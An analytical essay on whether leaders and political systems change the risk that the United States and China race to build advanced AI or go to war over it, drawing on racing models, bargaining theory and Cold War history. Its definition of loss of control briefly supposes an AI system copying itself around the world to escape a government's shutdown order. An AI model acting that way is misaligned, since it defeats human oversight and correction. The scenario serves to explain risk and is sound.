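# Leaders, political systems and the risk of great-power war over advanced AI

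## The question and the terms it needs

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and officials in both countries see it as a source of military power. Their rivalry could turn into an arms race or a war, and whether it does may depend partly on who governs the two countries and under what rules. Political scientists have asked for decades whether democracies fight less than autocracies, whether rulers whom nobody can remove fight more, and whether individual leaders matter much. For advanced AI, the question is whether a different leader or a different kind of government in either country would change the chance that the two race to build the technology or go to war over it.

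As of December 2026 the United States is slightly ahead in AI. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about six months, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. In November the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in third countries, a practice that supplies an estimated 24 percent of China's AI computing power, as Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* reports. The same month Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this. The two countries are still competing over AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the agreement does not affect that competition,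 according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

### Terms

A *great power* is a state able to fight any other state in the world. Today that mainly means the United States, China and Russia. States can gain and lose this status. The political scientist Jack Levy's list of great powers, which Goldstein reprints in *Data Analysis 3*, includes Japan only from 1905, the year it defeated Russia, to 1945. A *great-power war* is sustained combat between the armed forces of two or more great powers, such as the Crimean War of 1853 to 1856, in which Britain and France fought Russia. By Levy's list, the Vietnam War was not a great-power war because the United States was the only great power that fought in it.

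In an *arms race*, two or more rivals build up military capability quickly because of each other. Two countries that buy weapons for unrelated reasons are not in one. Britain and France ran two arms races, from 1840 to 1866 and from 1884 to 1904, as Siverson and Ward (2002) recall in *The Long Peace*, and neither ended in war. The United States and China may not be in one now. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see less secrecy and looser controls on technology so far than in the nuclear arms race, and they find little public evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first.

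*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. A single system that outdid the best human experts at weapons design, diplomacy and software would qualify, but nobody has built one. A chess program is too narrow to count because it can only play chess. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI of any kind, and the White House says that Xi has agreed to the usage, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that the US and Chinese governments announced in September 2026 is therefore a channel about AI in general.

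A *decisive advantage* is a lead large enough to let one state impose its will on all others. The American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 did not give the United States one, since the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe during those years. An AI system that could find and destroy all of a rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers might be enough, because the rival could no longer strike back. Rendall and colleagues discuss that possibility and the doubts of the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such a system even if a superintelligence ran it.

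*Loss of control* is an outcome in which no government or company can direct or stop powerful AI systems. Suppose a government orders a system shut down and then discovers that the system has copied itself onto computers around the world. A race could end this way without a war, so war is only one of the risks of racing.

*Regime type* refers to the rules for who governs a state and who can remove them. American voters choose a president every four years, and the constitution bars anyone from being elected to the office more than twice. In China, Communist Party leaders choose the ruler, and voters cannot remove him.

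### Three paths

Claims that some government or leader "makes war more likely" tend to run together three separate causal paths.

A government or leader can influence whether a country races to develop advanced AI. A president who believes that the first country to reach superintelligence will dominate the rest has a reason to remove safety rules that slow the work. Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration cites the danger of falling behind competitors when it opposes regulation, as Rendall and colleagues point out.

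Racing could also lead to war, whoever is in charge. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave less time for decisions in a crisis. It would also make each side unsure how strong the other was and afraid of a sudden leap by the other.

The remaining path leads from the government or leader directly to war, without a race. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) describes a possible case. Autocrats often distrust their own soldiers, and a ruler who fears that officers would refuse an order to launch nuclear weapons may hand part of their job to software. That removes the risk of disobedience, but it also removes people who might catch an error. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system showed an incoming American attack, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction instead.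 A state that had automated his post would have lost that check, and it could have done so for purely domestic reasons.

Horowitz writes that there is not yet the evidence for an empirical judgment about AI and nuclear stability. He also gives another reason why a state might automate, which is that it doubts enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike to hit back. Russia has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers. It is an autocracy, and it also sees itself as weaker than the United States in conventional forces, so its behavior fits both explanations. Nearly all research on regimes and war has the same difficulty telling explanations apart.

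A little arithmetic shows why the paths need separate treatment. Let *r* be the chance of a race, *w*₁ the chance of war if there is a race, and *w*₀ the chance of war if there is none. The overall chance of war, *W*, is then:

*W* = *r* × *w*₁ + (1 − *r*) × *w*₀

Evidence that a certain kind of leader avoids arms races does not settle whether that leader is safer overall, and a leader who races eagerly may still be good at keeping the peace. In an invented example, the chance of a race is 60 percent, and the chance of war is 10 percent if there is a race and 5 percent if there is not. The overall chance of war is then 8 percent. A new leader who halves the chance of a race, and changes nothing else, lowers it only to 6.5 percent. A leader who races just as hard but handles crises well enough to halve both chances of war lowers it to 4 percent.

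### The person and the constitution

The phrase "government or leader" also covers two different causes, the political system and the person in charge. If Xi Jinping, with all his present beliefs, had to win American elections, get his budgets through Congress and leave office after two terms, any difference between what he did there and what he does in Beijing would be a *regime effect*. If Kamala Harris had won the American election of 2024, any difference between her AI policy and Trump's would be a *leader effect*, because the constitution would be the same.

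Nobody can run these experiments. We can only compare cases like Trump under the American constitution and Xi under the Chinese one, which differ in leader, rules, wealth, history and neighbors all at once. The effects of leaders and constitutions are also hard to separate because constitutions help select leaders. Winning a primary election takes different skills from rising through the Communist Party. Constitutions also determine how far leaders can act on their own views, so the leader effect may be large in one country and small in another.

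American policy on chip exports is about as close to a natural test as current events allow. In January 2025 Joe Biden's administration issued a rule that required licenses for exports of advanced AI chips worldwide. That May, days before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, and late in the year Trump allowed the chipmaker Nvidia to sell China its H200, a powerful though not top-of-the-line chip. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* traces the sequence. Up to that point it looks like a leader effect, because the policy reversed within months of a new president taking office under the same constitution. But in November 2026 the same administration formally replaced Biden's rule with tighter controls of its own, which cover Southeast Asian countries that had been used to get around the restrictions. A change of leader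 cannot explain this partial return to Biden's policy, because Trump was still president. Comparing only the spring of 2025 with the winter before it would therefore have overstated the effect of the change of president.

### Why the evidence is thin

No great powers have fought a war over AI, so the evidence has to come from their wars over other things, and there are few of those. Using the Correlates of War project, a standard database of armed conflict, Siverson and Ward list ten wars since 1816 with a major power on each side. Levy's list, which Goldstein reprints, has 64 great-power wars between 1495 and 1975, but only nine began after 1815. Siverson and Ward include the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 to 1905, while Levy leaves it out because he treats Japan as a great power only from the end of that war. With so few cases, one such decision changes the total by a tenth.

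Both standard lists include one great-power war since 1945, the Korean War, in which Chinese troops fought American, British and French troops between 1950 and 1953. Levy counts China as a great power from 1949, and the Correlates of War project does so from 1950. The common claim that there has been no great-power war since 1945 therefore holds only if Korea is left out. Scholars who leave it out question whether China had become a major power by then, which seems a weak objection to make about a country that fought the United States and its allies to a stalemate. China had no nuclear weapons at the time, however, and neither list contains a war between two great powers that both had them, as the United States and China do today.

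Scholars also disagree about whether the long calm needs a special explanation. Levy used the record of the previous five centuries to put the probability of 44 years without a great-power war at about 0.005. Siverson and Ward reply that the calm was fairly ordinary. They look at pairs of states, or *dyads*, and find that major-power pairs spent 2,660 years at peace between 1816 and 2000. Within those years they count 881 unbroken stretches of 42 years, the length they give to the Cold War peace, and so put the probability of such a peace at about one in three. But their figure is for a single pair, while Levy's is for all the great powers, and it is much easier for one pair to stay at peace than for every pair to do so at once. The stretches also overlap, so the peace between Britain and France from 1816 to 1940 supplies 84 of them. A better point in Siverson and Ward's favor is that there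 were fewer pairs to go to war, about 12 in an average year between 1947 and 2000 against about 20 between 1871 and 1913. If they are even partly right, nuclear weapons, democracy and wise leaders all deserve somewhat less credit for the calm than they usually get.

Ten wars are too few to separate the influence of regime type from that of wealth, alliances or geography. Researchers therefore study *militarized disputes*, which are threats, displays or uses of force between states, because there are thousands of them, enough for statistical analysis. If one type of government gets into fewer disputes, they infer that it probably gets into fewer wars as well.

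The inference works only if disputes turn into wars at a steady rate, and disputes among the major powers have not. J. David Singer, whose figures Siverson and Ward cite, found that 14 percent of disputes with a major power on each side became wars before 1939, and that the share has been close to zero since 1946. A form of government that prevented fifty disputes would have prevented seven wars at the older rate and almost none at the newer one. Small clashes and large wars may also have different causes. A leader might order shots fired near a patrol boat to please voters or generals, but stop well short of a war that could destroy the capital. Findings about disputes are therefore modest evidence about great-power war. They are even weaker evidence about a war over AI, because rivals can count each other's missiles and planes far more easily than they can measure each other's AI.

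### Forecasts

Because the historical record settles so little, some organizations ask people what they expect. The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, surveyed 447 strategists and foresight specialists from 72 countries in November and December 2025 and published the results on February 10, 2026. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 40 percent expected a world war among great powers within ten years. Of those, 43 percent thought it would most likely start over Taiwan or in the East or South China Sea. About half of the respondents were Americans, and about three-quarters were over 50.

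The 40 percent is a share of people, but it is easy to misread as the chance of war. Someone who thinks war is 51 percent likely counts as expecting it, as does someone who is certain of it. If 40 percent of a group put the chance above 50 percent and the rest put it below, the group's average estimate could be anywhere from 20 to 70 percent.

Other forecasts give explicit probabilities. As of September 2026, some 3,300 people on the forecasting site Metaculus had collectively put the chance of a third world war before 2050 at 22 percent. *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?*, the Metaculus question, counts only wars with at least ten million deaths and lists the early arrival of AI that matches or exceeds human ability as one factor that raises the risk. In a survey presented by Harvard's Belfer Center, experts gave a median estimate of 5 percent for a nuclear catastrophe on the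 same scale by 2045. These estimates differ partly because the questions count different events and partly because different people answered them. Neither the Atlantic Council's headline figure nor the one from Metaculus shows how much the odds would change if someone else governed in Washington or Beijing.

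## What turns competition over AI into a race

American and Chinese companies would compete over AI even if their governments were close allies, just as Google and OpenAI compete within the United States. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) notes that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin pressed the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win. These companies are competing for customers and profit, and several can do well at once. The competition becomes an arms race when governments pursue military capability in response to each other. One rough test is what a country would do if its rival stopped. If every Chinese developer shut down tomorrow, American companies would still compete with one another, so much of the speed of American AI development is probably not a reaction to China.

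In a race to adopt AI, countries compete to put it to use fastest in factories, hospitals and armies. Abraham and colleagues at the American research organization RAND cite evidence that the United States is more focused on building the most advanced models and China on spreading their use. Both countries can gain from adoption, since a Chinese hospital that finds cancers earlier takes nothing from an American one. Adoption is also less likely to give anyone a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that if AI spreads gradually, as industrial technology did, rival states can keep up by developing and adopting their own. They add that the United States could pursue a general technological lead over China, which they took to be the dominant policy in Washington, without racing to superintelligence.

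Governments cannot always tell which contest a rival is in, because the same chips and models are used in all of them. If an American president scraps a safety rule to help exporters, Chinese leaders may think the United States is rushing to build a weapon.

Formal models of AI racing leave most of this out. They describe a contest to develop one very powerful technology first, in which each side can speed up by taking fewer precautions. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) distinguishes this contest from a build-up of existing weapons. The main dangers of building up missiles are war and wasted money, whereas developing a new technology may cause a disaster that harms everyone, including the winner. These models help identify which assumptions lead to a race, including several about what leaders want and believe. They are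 not evidence of what governments will do.

### Trading safety for speed

Most of the models derive from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short Oxford report that became a journal article in 2016. It describes teams that each have some skill at building AI and each choose a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

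Suppose first that nobody knows how skilled anyone is, themselves included. A team that cuts its safety a little gains a slightly better chance of winning, but it also makes disaster slightly more likely if it does win. It keeps cutting until the gain and the loss balance. With *n* teams, and skill that varies evenly between 0 and *µ*, that happens at a safety level of

*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at full safety if the result is above 1. Let *µ* be 1. Two teams with maximum enmity then settle on a safety level of 0.5, which means an even chance of disaster. Five such teams settle on 0.2, and disaster becomes 80 percent likely. If the two teams halve their enmity instead, the formula gives full safety and the risk disappears. Their technology is the same as before, and all that has changed is how much each minds the other's success.

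Armstrong and colleagues' more surprising result is that knowing more about the teams' skill can raise the risk of disaster. When the teams are again bitter rivals but skill counts for more (*µ* = 2), their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows anyone's skill, 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and 42 percent if both know everything. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When both teams know they are nearly level, even the stronger one cuts corners on safety, because only a small lead protects it.

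### What rivals know about each other

In that model the higher score always wins, which leaves no room for luck in research. Emery-Xu and colleagues put luck back in. They give each state a performance level *k*, again its capability minus its safety, and write the chance that the first state wins as

1 / (1 + e^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. A lead of 0.1 in performance gives a 52 percent chance of winning when *m* is 1, and 88 percent when *m* is 20. Cutting corners buys little in the first case and a great deal in the second, so more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

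Luck also affects whether openness makes a race safer. If two states learn how far along they both are, the one behind may stop trying if the gap is large, but both may cut corners if it is small. In a simulation of two hostile states, Emery-Xu and colleagues found openness more dangerous than secrecy when *m* was above about 6, and safer below that. Openness should therefore help early on, when nobody knows what will work, and may do harm near the end of the race.

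An arms control inspector who checks that a rival has paused AI development will probably also learn how close the rival was to success. Late in a race, that knowledge could tempt both sides to start again.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the argument with Cold War cases, which fit it unevenly. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly in response. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Ignorance may explain those 40, but by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000, nearly all built after it learned it was ahead. Something other than fear of being behind must have driven most of the build-up. South Africa, another of their cases, secretly built six nuclear weapons between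 the 1970s and 1990 without setting off a race, but it is not clear who would have raced against it if the program had been public.

The satellite race is a better example. President Dwight Eisenhower gave the American satellite program low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The launch was public and the Soviet lead was small, and he promptly sped up the program. The United States put a satellite in orbit four months after Sputnik.

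The atomic bomb best illustrates decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the Americans and British knew roughly what to build and how long it would take, and both secrecy and spending increased. The United States went ahead with its first test in 1945, although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues had by then calculated that this was improbable, but they were still somewhat uneasy. The project had started out of fear of a German bomb. Albert Einstein, who had urged Franklin Roosevelt to act, later said that he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

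A race may be more dangerous when one side is close behind than when the two are level or far apart. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology, while a capable and very hostile one is more willing to gamble. China is usually estimated to be about six months behind the United States, which makes it a capable laggard, so the danger would depend largely on how hostile its leaders are and how hostile they think Washington is.

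### Prisoner's dilemma or trust game

Two governments might both see the danger and still fail to slow down. The standard explanation is the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither defected. People who say a pause is impossible because China would never stop are usually describing this game.

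Abraham and colleagues work out when the description is right. Two countries each choose a normal pace or an accelerated one with fewer precautions. The prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic and military importance. The first country to build it gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. Accelerating against a careful rival is then worthwhile if

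(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

With *A* at 1, *B* at 0 and *x* at 0.1, the left side is 0.4. If the cost is below 0.4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If it is above 0.4, neither country wants to accelerate against a careful rival, but each still wants to if its rival accelerates. The game then has two stable outcomes, and which one the countries reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

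The bad outcome persists in this model however large *c* is, because one reckless country brings the whole cost on both, and the second adds no danger by being reckless too. The model seems too pessimistic if two hurried projects are more likely to fail than one.

Abraham and colleagues also let the game run over many rounds, with AGI arriving at random in one of them. Cooperation becomes easier to sustain, because a country that cheats today can expect its rival to accelerate from then on. It also helps if both countries benefit substantially from the normal pace in the meantime. But this works only while both sides think AGI is probably some way off. As AGI starts to look imminent, the threat of future punishment weakens and the advantage of being first grows, so a pact that held for years could fail when the countries most needed it. In later work for RAND, *Equilibrium Strategies on the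 Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds risks that accumulate over time and suggests that these could create conditions for cooperation.

Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is a *trust dilemma*, or stag hunt, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because each side prefers to hold back if the other does. They argue that the assumptions behind racing are also reasons not to race. People who want to race assume that superintelligence could overpower any military on Earth, but a state that lost control of such a system would then be as helpless as its enemies. The advantage would also have to come from a very sudden leap in ability, since rivals could match gradual progress, and a sudden leap leaves the least time to work out how to control the system. A frightened rival might attack before the project was finished, and even a successful project would give its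 managers enormous power at home.

In one example, rational leaders race despite the danger. American leaders believe there is a 10 percent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence. They also believe that if they hold back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which they consider as bad as losing control. They build because the 10 percent risk is lower. If an agreement that each side could verify reduced the 20 percent risk to 5 percent, the same leaders should hold back.

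The checking does not have to be perfect. Katzke and Futerman give each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Suppose a state gets 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone, which is the order their argument requires. It should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival is holding back too. Katzke and Futerman also expect cheating to be hard to hide, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centers, although they concede that smaller or more scattered ones would be harder to monitor.

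The argument works only on leaders who accept its premises. A leader who thinks superintelligence would be both decisive and easy to control still faces the prisoner's dilemma that Abraham and colleagues describe, and would have a reason to cheat on a treaty.

### When a pause pays

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) combines the two games in one model. Two states choose whether to race or pause, and each state's best choice depends on four variables. The first is the capability gap between the front-runner and the laggard. *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 if losing is as good as winning to 1 if the winner takes everything. *C* is the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. *σ* is technological uncertainty, which plays much the same role as luck does for Emery-Xu and colleagues.

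Roussel and colleagues assume that a racing state that wins causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time and that a pausing state never does. They base the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers. In the largest, with more than 2,700 respondents, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, while median estimates for human extinction are often around 5 percent. An older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 percent. The 15 percent is a judgment that falls between these estimates. The surveys also covered AI in general, not how much risk racing adds, so the true difference between racing and pausing could be much smaller.

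For two equally capable states, the formulas in Roussel and colleagues' appendix give these values of *C*, above which a state should pause:

| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Uncertainty (*σ*) | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |

In the first row, both states race if catastrophe is less than 1.59 times as bad as winning is good. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption. If the ratio is between 1.59 and 8.86, a world they call Trust, each state should do what the other does. Above 8.86, in Safe Harmony, each state pauses whatever the other does. More uncertainty or a smaller prize lowers the thresholds, so pausing makes sense over a wider range of ratios.

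The remaining world, Subversion, appears when one state is ahead. Suppose the front-runner would win 88 percent of the time if both states behaved alike, with the other values as in the first row. The front-runner should pause whatever the laggard does once *C* is above 1.35. The laggard will not join a pause until *C* is above 3.56, because racing is its only good chance of winning. If both governments put *C* at 2, the front-runner pauses and the laggard keeps racing. Americans who worry that China would exploit a pause have a point, although whether it would depends on how bad Chinese leaders think a catastrophe would be.

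### A worked example

An invented example, simpler than any of these models, helps show the role of belief. Two states each choose whether to race or pause. Pausing means developing AI slowly and safely, so one of them still wins in the end. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −*C* to everyone. Each state that races adds an independent 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, a state that races alone wins 90 percent of the time. If both race or both pause, each has an equal chance of winning.

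A lone racer avoids catastrophe 85 percent of the time and wins 90 percent of those times, which is worth 0.85 × 0.9, or 0.765, minus 0.15*C* for the risk. If both race, the chance that neither causes a catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72 percent. A state's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.5 | 0.085 − 0.15*C* |
| State races | 0.765 − 0.15*C* | 0.361 − 0.278*C* |

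If the rival pauses, racing is the better choice when *C* is below about 1.77. If the rival races, that threshold rises to about 2.17, mainly because pausing then removes only 13 percentage points of risk instead of 15. So below 1.77 racing is best whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 1.77 and 2.17 each side does best to copy the other. Above 2.17 pausing is always best, an outcome that cannot occur in Abraham and colleagues' model.

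If a leader who sets *C* at 3 faces one who sets it at 1, the first pauses and the second races. The pause lowers the risk of catastrophe to 15 percent, from about 28 percent if both had raced. But the rival wins 76.5 percent of the time and the cautious leader's country only 8.5 percent. Few leaders could defend those odds at home, and a successor who set *C* at 1 would start racing again.

So far losing has been worth 0. The thresholds move a long way if it is worth something else:

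| Value of losing | Racing always best if *C* is below | Pausing always best if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 1.77 | 2.17 |
| −1 | 4.53 | 5.33 |

If losing is worth 0.5, perhaps because the winner would share the benefits and leave the loser alone, both of these leaders pause, even the one who worries less about AI. If losing is worth −1, both race, even the one who thinks a catastrophe would be three times as bad as winning is good. Fear of the rival's victory matters as much as fear of catastrophe, so a believable promise about how the winner would treat the loser could do as much to stop a race as a convincing demonstration that AI is dangerous.

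That result depends on what a pause is. In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, a mutual pause means that nobody builds superintelligence. Nobody loses in that case, and a state that builds alone cannot lose either, so it only has to compare its gamble with the status quo. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe is enough to make holding back the better choice, provided the rival holds back too. How bad losing would be does not change this threshold, though it does affect how sure each side must be that the other has stopped.

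The prospect of a milder defeat could even encourage racing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points to a weakness in models that treat defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe. States would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. Accounting for this preference can make breaking an agreement more tempting, because losing the race is then less terrible. So reassuring the likely loser helps if the agreement is to go slowly, but may make cheating look safer if the agreement is to stop altogether.

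### Whose beliefs count

Nobody can measure *C*, or how bad a Chinese or an American victory would be. Leaders have to estimate these things, often with conflicting advice, and they act on their estimates. Donald Trump's slogan that whoever wins AI wins amounts to a belief that *W* is close to 1. A president who thought that the loser would catch up within a year, or that the winner would behave decently, would be playing a different game, even if nothing about China had changed.

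A new leader can therefore change the game even if the technology stays the same. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, which should make a pause more likely. They cite open letters, opinion polls, Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain that year. But much of the government action they list dates from 2023 and 2024, and the American part came from Biden's administration. Trump's administration has since opposed regulation. A government's estimate of the risk can fall as well as rise, and an election can change it quickly.

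The type of government may matter too. In the 2023 working version of their paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies are more averse to a disaster than autocracies, just as they tend to be more careful about casualties in war. Under that assumption, a democracy cuts its own safety further when competing with a careless autocracy than with another democracy. This result follows from the assumption and is not evidence for it. The analogy with war may not hold, because soldiers' deaths are visible and voters can punish leaders for them, while a small chance of losing control of an AI system is invisible and hard to explain in a campaign.

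Leaders' beliefs about *C* could plausibly converge as evidence comes in, at least if the warnings come early enough. If AI systems start to escape control in obvious ways, an American president and a Chinese one may reach similar conclusions whatever they thought before. Their beliefs about each other may not converge, because the missile race shows that a mistaken belief about a rival can last for years when the rival has reasons to mislead. The value of losing is partly a moral and political judgment, on which more evidence about AI would not make Trump and Xi agree. Whether losing to a democracy would be less bad is a separate dispute.

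### What the models leave out

All of these models of international racing treat each country as a single player with clear goals, but real governments contain people who want different things. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the American party in power also competes with the other party, with an election every four years, and may prefer a policy that helps it win to one that serves the country over decades. Military services and companies can gain from a race even when the country does not, and they lobby accordingly. According to the former nuclear war planner Daniel Ellsberg, whom Emery-Xu and colleagues cite, the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. If a race were only a response to a rival, the risk-taking should have eased then.

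These omissions both weaken and strengthen the case that leaders matter. If lobbies and agencies set the pace, replacing the president may change little. But if a country has no single settled interest, whoever is in charge has more room to decide what its interest is.

Firms are the other large omission, because Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide how fast their companies go. American companies largely set their own pace, so a president who wanted a pause would have to compel or persuade them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models the companies' choices. It followed a call in September 2026 by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, to slow AI development so that safety work could catch up. In its model, two firms choose a speed at every moment, from a complete pause to a flat-out race, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. In the cooperative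 pattern, the leading firm runs a limited distance ahead of what is safe, then waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. When the danger is moderate, both this pattern and an all-out race are stable, so firms can get stuck in a race they could have avoided. This can happen even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

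## How a race could end in war

Two governments can race for years without fighting. Both know that a war would destroy part of whatever they were competing for. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats the central puzzle about war as why two sides that can see fighting would harm them both do not avoid it by agreeing in advance on something like the result they expect.

An invented example shows why such an agreement should exist. Two states dispute territory worth 100. The stronger one would win a war 60 percent of the time, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is worth 50 to the stronger state and 30 to the weaker one, so both do better with any split that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70. That range exists because both sides lose something by fighting, however badly each wants the territory. A good explanation of a war therefore has to show why the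 two sides failed to reach a deal that both would have preferred to war.

### Private information and commitment problems

One reason is *private information*. Leaders know things about their own forces and their willingness to fight that their rivals do not, and they have reasons to bluff about both. Suppose the stronger state knows it would win 80 percent of the time, which makes war worth 70 to it, but the weaker state thinks the odds are even. The weaker state will give up no more than 60, so there is no deal that both would accept. Russia and Japan were in roughly this position before their war of 1904. The tsar and his advisers thought Japan would not dare attack. Japan had studied Russia's weaknesses in the region and knew how much its own army had improved, but it could not use that knowledge in the negotiations. The Russians would not have believed a boast, and a detailed account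 of Japan's plan would have helped them defeat it.

AI is likely to create more secrets of this kind. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, notes that satellites can show how large a rival's data centers are but not what is running in them, and that the problem will grow if developers keep their best models to themselves. A government that had broken into its rival's command network could not prove it without showing the rival what to repair. Leaders therefore have to guess at each other's capabilities, and a crisis may not correct their guesses. Fearon found that leaders often revise their view of how determined an opponent is, but he knew of no clear case in which a leader took an opponent's firmness as a sign that his own side was more likely to lose.

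Better information does not always make war less likely. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives the example of Britain before the Second World War. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, the top official at the British Foreign Office warned against assuming that Hitler would expand further east once he also had the German-speaking parts of Czechoslovakia. By the summer of 1939, British leaders understood Hitler much better, which made them more willing to fight.

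The other main reason is the *commitment problem*, in which a bargain fails because one side expects the other to break it after growing stronger. This explains *preventive war*, in which a state attacks now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. In Fearon's account, the weakening state fears the peace it will have to accept once it can no longer refuse, even if it doesn't expect its rival to attack. German leaders in 1914 worried about the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise that it would never push Germany's ally Austria too hard in the Balkans, but nobody could have held a stronger Russia to that promise.

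The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon, more cautiously, thinks German leaders hoped that Russia would back down in 1914, so their fear of its growth made them more willing to gamble but did not cause the war by itself. These wars also all took place before nuclear weapons existed, which limits what we can learn from them about the United States and China.

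### A preventive war in numbers

An example with invented numbers, based on Powell's reasoning, shows how large the temptation to attack early can be. Two states dispute a prize worth 1 in the present period and 3 over all later periods, or 4 in total. One state would win a war today with probability 0.6, but with probability only 0.2 after its rival's AI matures. The winner keeps the prize for good, and war reduces the state's payoff by a share *c* of the prize in every period, so attacking today is worth 4 × (0.6 − *c*).

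If the state waits, the most its rival can give it today is the whole of the present prize, which is worth 1. Later, the rival will offer only just enough to keep it from fighting. That is 0.2 − *c*, or nothing at all once *c* reaches 0.2. So even if the rival concedes everything today, attacking pays when

4 × (0.6 − *c*) > 1 + 3 × max(0, 0.2 − *c*)

which is true whenever *c* is below 0.35.

With *c* at 0.1, attacking is worth 2 to the weakening state and waiting is worth at most 1.3. A permanent 60–40 split would be worth 2.4 to that state and 1.6 to its rival, which would get only 1.2 from a war if it bore the same cost. Both would prefer the split to fighting, and the rival might promise it sincerely. But both know in advance that once the rival's AI had matured, the rival could cut the other state's share from 60 percent to 10 without provoking a war.

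A leader has to supply most of these numbers by judgement, and small differences matter:

| Chance of winning later | Value of the future, compared with the present | Attack pays if *c* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 times | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | 3 times | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 3 times | never pays |
| 0.2 | 10 times | 0.51 |
| 0.2 | the same | never pays |

A leader who expects AI to change the balance of power only a little has no reason to attack, even if war would do little damage. Patience can make war more likely, because a leader who cares a great deal about the distant future has more reason to attack than one who does not.

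Nuclear weapons raise *c*. Suppose conventional fighting costs 0.1 times the value of the prize and a nuclear exchange would add 5 times its value. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the leader believes the chance of a nuclear exchange is below 5 percent. A leader who puts that chance at 10 percent but personally escapes half of the costs would also attack, because that leader acts as if *c* were half as large.

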